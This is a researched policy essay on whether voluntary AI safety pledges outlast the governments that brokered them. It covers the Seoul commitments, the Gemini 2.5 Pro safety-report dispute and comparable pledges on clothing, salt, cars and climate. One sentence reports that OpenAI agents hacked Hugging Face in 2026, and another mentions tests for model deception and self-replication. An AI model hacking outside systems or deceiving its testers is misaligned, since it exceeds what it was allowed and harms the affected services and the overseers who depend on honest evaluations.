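The question is harder because Trump signed the accord, whereas Biden announced the 2023 pledges without signing them as a party. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and added, "I signed it as president" (*Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, The Jerusalem Post). Taken literally, his words suggest that he signed for the office, which his successor will also hold. But all four steps are for companies to take, and none gives the president a duty that a successor could inherit or refuse.

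The parts of the accord inside the companies have the best chance of lasting. An audit contract or a board committee doesn't expire when a president leaves office, and Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028 regardless of who is president. The task force is much more vulnerable, because its chair and the science director are political appointees and the next president could disband it on the first day. The companies' promise would remain, but nobody in government would be asking about it, as has been the case with the 2023 commitments since January 2025.

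If a pledge ended whenever a new president brokered another, the Joint Commitment could last only until Trump's successor brokered one. The companies that signed both pledges therefore have a reason to be careful about claiming that the Joint Commitment replaced the 2023 commitments.

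## What became of the UK-brokered pledges after the 2024 election?

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the Seoul commitments but has done little to hold companies to them. It added four signatories, and in 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government expected every company to stand by its agreement. When critics accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments that year, ministers gave no view on whether the company had. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but as of December 2026 it has no timetable for a bill.

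### What Labour inherited

Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit. The news overshadowed the summit, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, which already raised the question of how a Labour government would approach AI.

Sunak's ministers had not been strict about earlier promises. At Bletchley in November 2023, companies committed to let the new AISI test their frontier models before release, according to a ministerial statement to UK Parliament. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four major developers involved had yet to give the institute that access by late April 2024. Asked by Computer Weekly when it would push for mandatory commitments, the technology department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

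Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. During the campaign, Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the election, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, TIME later reported. In November 2024 he told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working and that a bill would make them legally binding. Such a law would have replaced voluntary commitments with binding rules, as the duration clause in the 2023 White House commitments anticipated would happen in the United States.

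### Follow-up until February 2025

The new government began by helping companies carry out what they had promised Sunak. In November 2024, AISI co-hosted a conference in the San Francisco area where developers discussed the safety frameworks they were due to publish before the Paris summit. The UK government's closing announcement at Seoul had exempted companies that already had a framework.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The eight that had not included IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the British government does not appear to have criticised any company by name for missing it.

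Three days before the Paris summit opened, the government added Nvidia and the three other late signatories to its page. This is the strongest evidence that Labour adopted the commitments as its own, because a government that wanted them to lapse would be unlikely to recruit new signatories. It also complicates any theory that a pledge ends with the government that brokered it, because Nvidia made its promise after the July 2024 election.

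The British government also left the documents online. One of them, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), was an agreement between countries at the same summit. Its page now has a label noting that it dates from the Sunak government, but the label doesn't withdraw it.

### Paris, a new name and a missing bill

Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the leaders' declaration at the Paris summit. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

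The UK's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is weak evidence that Labour had disowned the Seoul commitments, although some people saw the refusal as a retreat from AI safety. The declaration was a statement by countries, and the companies' promises did not depend on it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also considered the commitments still in place for all twenty signatories after Paris, but thought their future was uncertain as the summits' focus shifted from risk to opportunity.

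On 14 February Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That focus fits the main part of the Seoul text, which is about severe risks, but fits less well with the list of best practices in the introduction, which includes research on societal risks. No other British office took on following up those promises.

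Meanwhile, the bill was repeatedly delayed. TIME noted reports from February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to move closer to the Trump administration's approach. In October, a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that, if rumours were right, the consultation on the bill would not begin until the new year. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, since the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would have left every model already on the market subject only to the voluntary commitments.

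### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The main test of the commitments under Labour began in March 2025, when Google released a new flagship model without a safety report. The company said the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The dispute ran for five months:

- 25 March: Google released the model as "experimental" and within days opened it to all its free users.
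- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental.
- 16 April: Google published a short model card, its usual form of safety report, 22 days after the release. It didn't mention outside testers.
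- 28 April: A 17-page update mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.
- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) had made much the same accusation in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April. They also asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, and Google did not answer.

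PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports put the number of signatories at 60, and the list now has 63. Of these, 36 sit at Westminster (14 MPs and 22 members of the House of Lords) and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, had its volunteers email their MPs asking them to sign.

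The letter's signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with the dates of the tests.

### Did Google break the commitments?

The campaign group PauseAI argued in a background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google had violated the "spirit" of the first paragraph of the Seoul text and had "explicitly" violated the eighth.

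The first paragraph commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It does not require outside testing in every case or set a date for publishing results. Google said it had run its own tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The campaigners were therefore probably right to claim only that Google had breached the spirit of the paragraph.

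The accusation about the eighth paragraph is much stronger. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" suggest that a company should say so even when no outsider took part. Google said nothing when journalists asked in April, and its reports that month named no outsiders. Google could reply that the paragraph sets no deadline and might require only a general description of its work with outsiders, not details for each model. Commercial secrecy would be a weaker defence, because the exception for sensitive information is in the seventh paragraph.

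Google did not use any of these arguments in its public statement. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and said that AISI and other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google said it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, confirming that the British government had not tested it before the public got it. Google's answers to TIME supplied most of the missing explanation five months late.

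Doshi's point about experimental releases is the least convincing part of Google's defence. It might be reasonable not to count a trial with a few thousand volunteers as deployment, but Google had offered this model to hundreds of millions of people. If calling a release experimental were enough to exempt it, a company could avoid the commitments for any model.

Google's rivals were doing no better. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, compared Google's model card with a similarly thin one from Meta for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and xAI had released none for Grok 4, according to TIME. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London. The letter is good evidence about Google's conduct but doesn't show that Google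 was the worst offender.

### What the government said about it

Ministers had three chances to give an opinion before the letter came out. In parliamentary questions in June and July 2025, members asked whether the Technology Secretary would discuss the commitments with Google, what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and what he was doing to make sure all signatories kept their promises.

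Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, gave nearly the same reply each time. In her first answer, *Google* (2025), Clark wrote, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that AISI was in discussions with all major developers about carrying out their safety frameworks, and she welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Five days later, asked directly about Gemini 2.5 Pro, she repeated the text and gave no assessment. Her third reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), was shorter and mentioned no steps beyond the discussions.

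Clark's first sentence is important evidence that the pledge survived the election. A year into the new government, a Labour minister spoke of the commitments in the present tense and expected all the companies to keep them. Google also said it was currently fulfilling them, and its critics accused it of breaking a promise that still applied. Nobody in the dispute suggested that the change of government had ended the commitments.

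Clark's other answers showed how little the government was prepared to do about a possible breach. Google said that AISI, which is part of Clark's technology department, received the model at some point after the release. The department may therefore have known what Google was refusing to say in public. The government has a respectable reason to be discreet, because developers hand over their models voluntarily and might stop if it embarrassed them. But that discretion makes it hard for the government to also judge publicly whether a company has kept its word.

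A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google had let AISI test its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests. If the question was right about Google, the company had improved on the point that the parliamentarians complained about, although the letter may not have been the reason.

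In practice, each company interprets the Seoul commitments for itself. Google decided what counted as deployment, and OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model. Outsiders could disagree in public, and their pressure may well have led Google to name its testers, but they couldn't settle the argument. Ministers were best placed to settle it and declined. Under the Seoul text, the United States has the best claim to more detailed information from Google because it is the company's home government.

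### The Manchester Compact and the calls for a law

The government's basic approach did not change when Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had refused to give a running commentary, became Minister for AI with a right to attend Cabinet. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to him about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. She asked whether the government believed "current voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies remain sufficient" or was considering new statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Like Clark, she treated the voluntary commitments as still in force.

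Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, also called for a law. It wanted a dedicated AI bill and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". Two of the committee's twelve members, Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed the letter to Google DeepMind.

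The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The summary of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), does not mention the Seoul commitments. A bill focused on the committee's concerns could leave out much of the Seoul text, including the promise to set thresholds for severe risk. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

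Burnham preferred to start with an international agreement. He had already said in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker one, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave Parliament's Liaison Committee the details of a proposed "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

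- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims come close to what companies had already promised at Seoul, but those commitments don't appear in the announcement. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and to Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. All three companies had signed a promise of transparency at Seoul, and Anthropic still listed it on its website that July. Burnham could have asked the companies to report their progress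 on it.

Burnham may have left out the Seoul commitments simply because he was proposing an agreement between countries and was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which the Seoul text doesn't single out. AISI also warned that day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Under the central Seoul promise, a company won't deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its threshold. The limitations AISI described are a serious problem for that promise, because a company can't know whether it is keeping it if it can't reliably measure its safeguards.

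The compact has not superseded the Seoul commitments. Burnham hopes G20 members will agree to it at their November 2027 summit, though he accepted that governments might need to act sooner. Even then, it would bind or guide only governments unless companies also signed something. He indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. The companies' own promises may therefore be the only British-brokered rules on severe AI risk for at least another year, which makes the government's silence about them harder to justify.

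### South Korea's part

The commitments were as much South Korea's as Britain's. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, welcomed them at the time and said that no country or company could achieve AI safety alone, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*.

South Korea then legislated, which Labour had only promised to do. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 under his successor, Lee Jae-myung, so it survived a much rougher change of government than Britain's. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

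The act overlaps with the first group of Seoul promises but doesn't replace them. It doesn't require companies to publish what level of risk they would consider intolerable, or to abandon a model that exceeds it. The Seoul text has no clause ending the commitments when regulation is introduced, so companies such as Naver and Samsung now have a legal duty in addition to their pledge.

A pledge should in theory be more likely to last with a second broker, because one government can keep asking about it if the other loses interest. A company would also find it awkward to claim that an election in London had cancelled a promise it made in Seoul. This protection depends on the two governments not losing power at around the same time, and on at least one of them following up with the companies. Both governments were out of power within thirteen months of the summit. Britain and South Korea also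 set up no joint office to monitor the companies, so each could leave the job to the other. They had already disagreed at Paris, where South Korea signed the declaration that Britain refused to sign.

Having South Korea as a second broker has probably made the Seoul commitments harder to cancel without making companies more likely to keep them. No South Korean official is known to have taken a position on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although South Korea had brokered Google's promise to the public as much as the UK had.

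### Continuity in Britain, hostility in America

The Gemini dispute also allows a fairly direct comparison between Britain and the United States, because Google's critics said the same missing report also broke its 2023 White House commitments. Nolan and Kahn thought those commitments almost certainly covered the model. Google's claim that the model beat its rivals supports their view, because the model would then be covered even if the frontier in the commitments moves with each new release.

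By that spring, Trump had attacked the policy behind the American pledges, while Labour was still adding signatories to the British ones. Yet neither government publicly found that Google had kept or broken its promise, and neither announced any consequence. Labour's support kept the commitments in place as official policy, and British ministers had to answer questions about them because members of Parliament can submit written questions. No American official had to answer similar questions about the 2023 pledges.

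The testing institutes fared better than the pledges in both countries. Each government renamed its institute in 2025, narrowed its focus to security and kept it working with developers. Britain gave its institute far more money and could point to more results. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was testing frontier models against "clear red lines", including deception and self-replication, according to Westminster Brief. This work covers some of the same dangers as the Seoul commitments. But AISI tests what a model can do, so a model could pass every test even if its developer had not published a framework or explained who had checked it.

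Labour has therefore neglected the Seoul commitments without disowning them, though its neglect is milder than Washington's. Ministers could end it without a new law or summit by publishing a yearly list of which of the twenty signatories have a current framework and which have explained the role of outside testers. The list would need only information that the companies promised to make public.

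## Which government-brokered pledges in other fields outlasted their government, and why?

The clearest survivor is a code on factory conditions that clothing and shoe companies announced with President Bill Clinton in 1997. A nonprofit took it over before he left office and still runs it. Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal faded within about five years of its launch in 2011, and no minister appears to have announced its end. Carmakers' promises to Barack Obama's administration on emissions and fuel economy formally remained in place, but the companies had reserved a way out, and their trade association used it a month after Donald Trump took office.

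### The clothing code that became an organisation

In August 1995 the American public learned that more than 70 people had been working in slavery behind barbed wire at a garment factory in California. Reports of child labour at well-known brands followed, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fair Labor*. Clinton called clothing and footwear companies, unions, and consumer, religious and human rights groups to the White House on 2 August 1996 (the date recorded in a Department of Justice document). They formed the Apparel Industry Partnership, which announced a workplace code and monitoring principles on 14 April 1997.

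At that point the clothing companies were in much the same position as the AI companies in July 2023. They had made public promises with a president's support, and no organisation existed to check on them. The partnership then spent two years designing one. The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999) sets out the procedure:

- A company applies with a plan for inspecting its suppliers, using its own staff and outside monitors accredited by the association. It pays between $5,000 and $100,000 a year, depending on its revenue.
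- The board decides whether to certify the company's brands on the basis of the outside monitors' reports, and whether to renew the certificate each year.
- If a company falls short, the board can suspend the certificate and put the company under a 90-day review. After that it can expel the company.

Six board members come from industry, six from labour and campaign groups, and one from the universities, with an independent chair. Expelling a company or changing the code takes two-thirds of the industry members and two-thirds of the labour and campaign members, so the companies can't weaken the code by themselves. The charter gives the US government no seat on the board, so the next president could not revoke the arrangement or dismiss board members.

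The association was close to Clinton at first. The White House's *Anti-Sweatshop Fair Labor Association Names Charles Ruff As Chair* (1999) records that its first chair had been Clinton's White House Counsel. But when Ruff was named, sixteen months before Clinton's term ended, the handover was already well under way. More than 120 colleges and universities had also decided to require the companies that make their branded clothing to meet the association's standards. A company that sold college sweatshirts would risk losing that business if it left the association, regardless of who was president.

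The association has operated under five presidents. By its own account, its programmes reached nearly 5,000 factories a year by 2010. It raised the minimum working age in its code to 15 in 2011, required members to publish lists of their factories from 2019, and banned them from sourcing from the Xinjiang region of China in 2020. In 2015 the US Department of Labor awarded it $4.87 million for work on child labour in Turkey, so an administration after Clinton's still found it useful.

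These figures measure the organisation's activity, not how much factory conditions improved. Two important participants, the unions and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, left as the partnership became the association, according to *Fair Labor Association*, a page on SourceWatch, a campaigning wiki hostile to the association. The association could survive their departure because its charter allowed human rights, consumer or religious groups to fill the labour seats.

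### The Responsibility Deal

Britain's Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said working in partnership would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

The Department of Health approved the pledges, published them on a dedicated website and collected a progress report from each partner every year. Of the 21 people in the group that oversaw the scheme, 16 came from industry, according to Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, had pulled out of the alcohol pledges before the launch because they thought industry's interests were coming first.

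The scheme then faded in stages:

- 5 November 2014: the alcohol group held its last meeting.
- May 2015: the Conservatives won the general election outright, and David Cameron stayed on as prime minister.
- 23 July 2015: Jane Ellison, a health minister, answered a question about whether the deal would be part of the government's new obesity plan. Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Obesity* (2015), was neither yes nor no.
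- 11 March 2016: the department told partners they need not send in that year's reports.
- April 2016: Lord Prior, another health minister, said there were no plans for any of the groups to meet.

Lord Prior's answer, reproduced in UKPOL's *Baroness Hayter of Kentish Town* (2016), shows a government neither continuing a pledge nor ending it. He said the government had "renewed priorities" and expected all partners to want to continue working towards their existing commitments, though it had just stopped asking for evidence that they were. He added that the department had never separately analysed the reports it already had.

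Researchers disagree about when the deal ended. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* (Bekker, Mays and colleagues, 2018) describes the government as quietly winding it down from 2015, while others have treated it as running until 2017. The number of partners was 776 in both March 2016 and May 2017, which suggests that by then the scheme existed only as a list. Ministers can lose interest in their own pledges, and the change of government can't explain much of the decline, because the alcohol group stopped meeting six months before the election and the same prime minister stayed in office afterwards.

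The deal had little effect on companies even while it was active. Knai and colleagues drew on an evaluation by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which compared what partners reported with what they had already been doing. Only 11% of the actions on alcohol likely resulted from the deal. The figures were 7% for health at work, 15% for physical activity and 26% for food, where the researchers said only that the deal might have encouraged the action. One business interviewee thought 99% of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

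Pledges with a number and a date could at least be judged. Companies had promised that by the end of 2013, 80% of bottles and cans would show the alcohol units, the official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. An independent report in 2014 found that 79.3% of labels had all three correct. Lord Prior said the pledge "was considered to be met", although the result was slightly below the target.

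### What happened to salt

The Responsibility Deal had itself replaced an older voluntary scheme after a change of government. From 2003 to 2010, mostly under Labour, the Food Standards Agency ran a programme to cut salt in food. The agency set targets for 85 kinds of food, measured progress independently and published the results. Ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did too little. The coalition that took office in 2010 moved salt into the Responsibility Deal. Companies kept the agency's targets for 2012, but industry set the later ones, and companies reported on their own progress.

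Supervision of salt reduction became looser while the companies, the products and the aim stayed much the same, so salt is an unusually good case for studying the effect of supervision. NutraIngredients' *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths* (2019) covered a study that tried to measure this effect with an interrupted time series. This method extends the trend from before an event to estimate what would have happened without it, then compares that estimate with what did happen.

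The researchers used five national surveys between 2000 and 2014, in which adults collected their urine for 24 hours. Most of the salt people eat leaves the body in urine, so measuring it is a much better guide than asking people what they ate. In the four later surveys, participants also took a tablet that showed whether they had collected the full day's urine. The researchers fitted one slope to the years up to 2010 and another to the years from 2011, separately for men and women and adjusting for age. They didn't allow for a sudden jump in 2011, because food companies change recipes gradually.

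Before the deal, men's average salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year and women's by 0.12 grams. After it, the yearly falls slowed by more than 40%, to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. If the earlier trend had continued, men's average intake in 2014 would have been about a quarter of a gram a day lower. Their average in 2000 was 10.5 grams a day.

The researchers ran both trends through a computer model of the English population and estimated that the slower decline caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. The study doesn't fully support the headline about deaths. Its central estimate was about 710 extra deaths from cardiovascular disease, but the middle half of the model's results ranged from 510 fewer deaths to 2,300 more.

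The study has no comparison group, and the later trend is based on only two surveys, from 2011 and 2014. The earlier decline might have slowed anyway, since companies presumably made the easiest cuts first. When the researchers assumed the decline would have tapered off even without the deal, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases fell from 9,900 to 6,100. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought salt reduction had stalled partly because many people find unsalted food unpalatable. The researchers accepted that they couldn't prove the deal caused the slowdown.

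*Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* is more encouraging. Using food diaries, it found that sodium intake in the UK fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17, mainly because manufacturers had changed their recipes. That period covers the end of the agency's programme as well as the deal, so the finding is consistent with the slowdown. It does show that food companies didn't simply put the salt back when supervision weakened, since keeping a recipe they had already changed took no further effort.

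The last salt targets expired at the end of 2017, and in July 2019 NutraIngredients reported that the UK had no active salt reduction strategy. The government later set new targets for 2024, which *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* treats as current policy. The aim of cutting salt has therefore outlasted several governments, with at least one long gap, though the deal that once included it no longer exists.

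### A similar Dutch programme that was extended

The Netherlands started a comparable scheme called All About Health at almost the same time. By January 2018, 684 organisations had signed 374 pledges. The scheme had no sanctions, organisations could leave at any time, and many pledged things they were already doing. In 2016, the year the British stopped asking for reports, the Dutch government extended the scheme to 2021.

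Bekker and colleagues compared the British and Dutch schemes by reanalysing interviews and documents from their evaluations. Neither scheme met the conditions earlier research had identified for an effective voluntary agreement, so better design can't explain why only the Dutch one continued. The researchers point instead to politics, since British governments alternate between opposed parties and can change policy sharply, while Dutch coalitions work by consensus and leave more to organisations outside the state. British companies also saw their pledges as something like a contract with the government, while the Dutch partners saw theirs as a commitment to a shared cause.

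A more practical difference is that the Dutch health ministry paid for a small office to keep the programme going by recruiting partners, publicising new pledges and running regular events. The government also reported on progress to Parliament at least once a year. But the Dutch also expected less of the programme. They wanted a social movement rather than quick, measurable results, which made it harder to declare the programme a failure.

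### The carmakers' letters of 2011

In July 2011 the Obama administration wanted to set greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for cars up to model year 2025. Thirteen manufacturers with more than 90% of US sales wrote letters of support, according to NHTSA, the federal agency for road safety and fuel economy. Each letter went to the Transportation Secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so who received the promise is much clearer than with the AI pledges.

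The companies drafted their commitments carefully, as the letter from General Motors' chief executive shows (Akerson, 2011). GM promised not to contest the standards if the federal agencies adopted them substantially as they had described and California accepted any car that met them. It also promised to use its "best efforts" to stop its trade associations from contesting them. But GM reserved "all rights" to contest the outcome of a mid-term evaluation, a later review of the standards for model years 2022 to 2025, because it thought those years were too uncertain.

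California made matching promises the day before, in a letter from the California Air Resources Board (2011), and reserved the same right over the evaluation. The state has its own authority over car emissions, and carmakers feared having to meet different rules in different states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Automobile and Truck Fuel Economy (CAFE) and Greenhouse Gas Standards*, California essentially agreed to accept the federal standards, and the companies agreed not to sue over them. Each side had something to lose if the other backed out.

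The EPA completed its part of the evaluation on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office, and kept the standards as they were. On 21 February a trade association for GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and nine other carmakers asked Trump's new EPA chief to withdraw that decision, according to Fortune's *GM, Toyota, VW and Other Automakers Urge Trump’s EPA Chief to Relax* (2017). The association went to court on 13 March and dropped the case a week later, after the EPA agreed to reconsider, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

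GM did not break its word, because it had reserved this right in writing, though environmentalists could reasonably feel betrayed. Its promise about trade associations didn't cover the evaluation either. But GM's promise not to fight the rule had become much less valuable, because such a promise matters when the government wants to defend the rule, and in 2017 the government was willing to weaken it.

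In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California, the other government in the original deal, to keep reducing emissions faster than the Trump administration was proposing to require. The first three had sent letters in 2011. The 2019 agreement was a new promise rather than a continuation of the old one, and California's legal powers gave the companies a reason to negotiate it after the federal government had lost interest.

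EPA's *2011 Commitment Letters for 2017-2025 Light-Duty National Program* still lists every letter on a government web page last updated in March 2026, under the second Trump administration. A pledge filed with an agency during rulemaking is evidently harder to lose than one published by the White House.

### The climate pledge of 2015

The American Business Act on Climate Pledge was a White House initiative, not an act of Congress. It launched with 13 large companies, which committed to at least $140 billion of low-carbon investment, according to Eos' *Leading Companies Take White House Climate Pledge*. That November, another 73 companies joined on one day, bringing the total to 154, according to *White House Announces Additional Commitments to the American Business Act on Climate*. The signatories included Adobe, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which all later signed the 2023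 White House commitments on AI.

The companies that signed the White House's *American Business Act on Climate Pledge* shared one sentence of principle and support for the coming climate agreement in Paris. Beyond that, each set its own goals, such as halving emissions or buying only renewable electricity. The pledge's web page names nobody to check the results and still contains template text, with sample promises to invest "[$XXX]" and to cut emissions by "X%". The page is now in the Obama archive, whose contents are "frozen in time".

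When Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, many companies publicly disagreed and joined states, cities and universities in a coalition called We Are Still In. Despite its name, this was a new statement with different organisers, and it supported the Paris Agreement rather than the 2015 pledge. The companies' general position had survived, but the White House list was little use for expressing it.

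A company that had set itself a target for 2025 still had that target after 2017. But because each company chose its own goals and no one collected the results, there was no way to judge whether the pledge as a whole had succeeded.

### The Hiroshima code for AI

Reporting on one AI pledge is already handled by an organisation outside any single government. In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks that Japan started at that year's Hiroshima summit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, then took on the reporting. In February 2025 it launched a common questionnaire on how developers follow the code, and it published the first companies' answers that April.

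By the following month, five of the seven leaders who issued the code had left office, including Biden, Sunak and Japan's Fumio Kishida. The reporting continued because the OECD ran it and it didn't depend on any one leader's office. But the companies describe their own conduct, so this is a much weaker check than a factory inspection. The OECD also answers to its member governments, which could still all lose interest at once.

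### The cases compared

| Pledge | Who held the text | Who monitored it | End date or exit | Did anyone declare it over? | What happened after the government left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clothing code, 1997 | A nonprofit, from 1999 | Outside monitors and the nonprofit's board | Yearly renewal; expulsion by vote | No | Still running, with a stricter code |
| UK Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Department of Health | Companies' own reports, until 2016 | None for the deal; dates for some pledges | No | Already fading before the 2015 election |
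| Dutch All About Health | Programme office paid for by the health ministry | Yearly reports to Parliament; outside researchers | Fixed term, extended to 2021 | No, as of 2018 | Extended by the government in 2016 |
| US carmakers' letters, 2011 | EPA and the Transportation Department | The agencies, through the rule itself | Right to contest the mid-term evaluation | No | Trade association used the reserved right in 2017 |
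| US climate pledge, 2015 | The White House | Nobody named | Dates set by each company | No | Archived; a new coalition formed in 2017 |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments; OECD for reporting | Companies' own reports, published by the OECD | None | No | Reporting began after three of the seven leaders had left |

Nobody formally ended any of these pledges. Governments rarely gain by announcing that a voluntary scheme has failed, and companies gain even less by saying they have stopped keeping a promise. The lack of any announcement about the 2023 White House commitments is therefore normal.

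### Custodians and reports

Whether a pledge has staff responsible for it seems to matter more than whether those staff work outside government. The Fair Labor Association is independent and the Dutch programme office was not, but both had staff whose work depended on the pledge. The Responsibility Deal belonged to a department with many other responsibilities. CAISI's testing agreements also fit this pattern, since they had an agency to look after them and survived the change of president in 2025.

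Being outside government still protects a pledge's custodian from an unfriendly minister. The nearest candidate for custodian of the 2023 commitments is the Frontier Model Forum, but its members are all AI companies, and most of the sixteen signatories don't belong to it. The clothing companies accepted a board where other members could outvote them on many questions, and they could not change the code alone. A forum made up only of companies could keep a pledge in place while quietly making it easier to meet.

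Regular reporting didn't save the Responsibility Deal. Its partners reported annually for several years, but the department never separately analysed the reports, and it could end the requirement with one message. In the Fair Labor Association, a company needs a good report to keep its certificate, and the certificate helps it keep its college customers. The 2023 commitments had no regular reporting and nothing that depended on it.

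### Second governments, end dates and laws

California was a useful second government because it could make its own rules and had a very large car market. South Korea, which co-brokered the Seoul commitments, has made less use of its position. The Hiroshima code had seven governments behind it, so no single election could end it, but this also made it easier for each government to leave the work to the others.

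A written end date forces somebody to decide what happens next. The British salt targets ran out in 2017 and the government eventually replaced them, whereas the Responsibility Deal had no end date and stopped being mentioned. A date can also let a pledge finish while its sponsors are still in office. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* describes a 2010 agreement between sixteen American food manufacturers and a nonprofit linked to Michelle Obama's health campaign. The manufacturers promised to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories by 2015 than in 2007. That deadline fell more than a year before the Obamas left the White House, so the pledge did not have to survive the change to the Trump administration.

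The drawback of an exit procedure is that companies may use it, as the carmakers' letters show. But everyone could see what GM had and hadn't promised. The 2023 White House text has no exit procedure, so a signatory can leave unnoticed.

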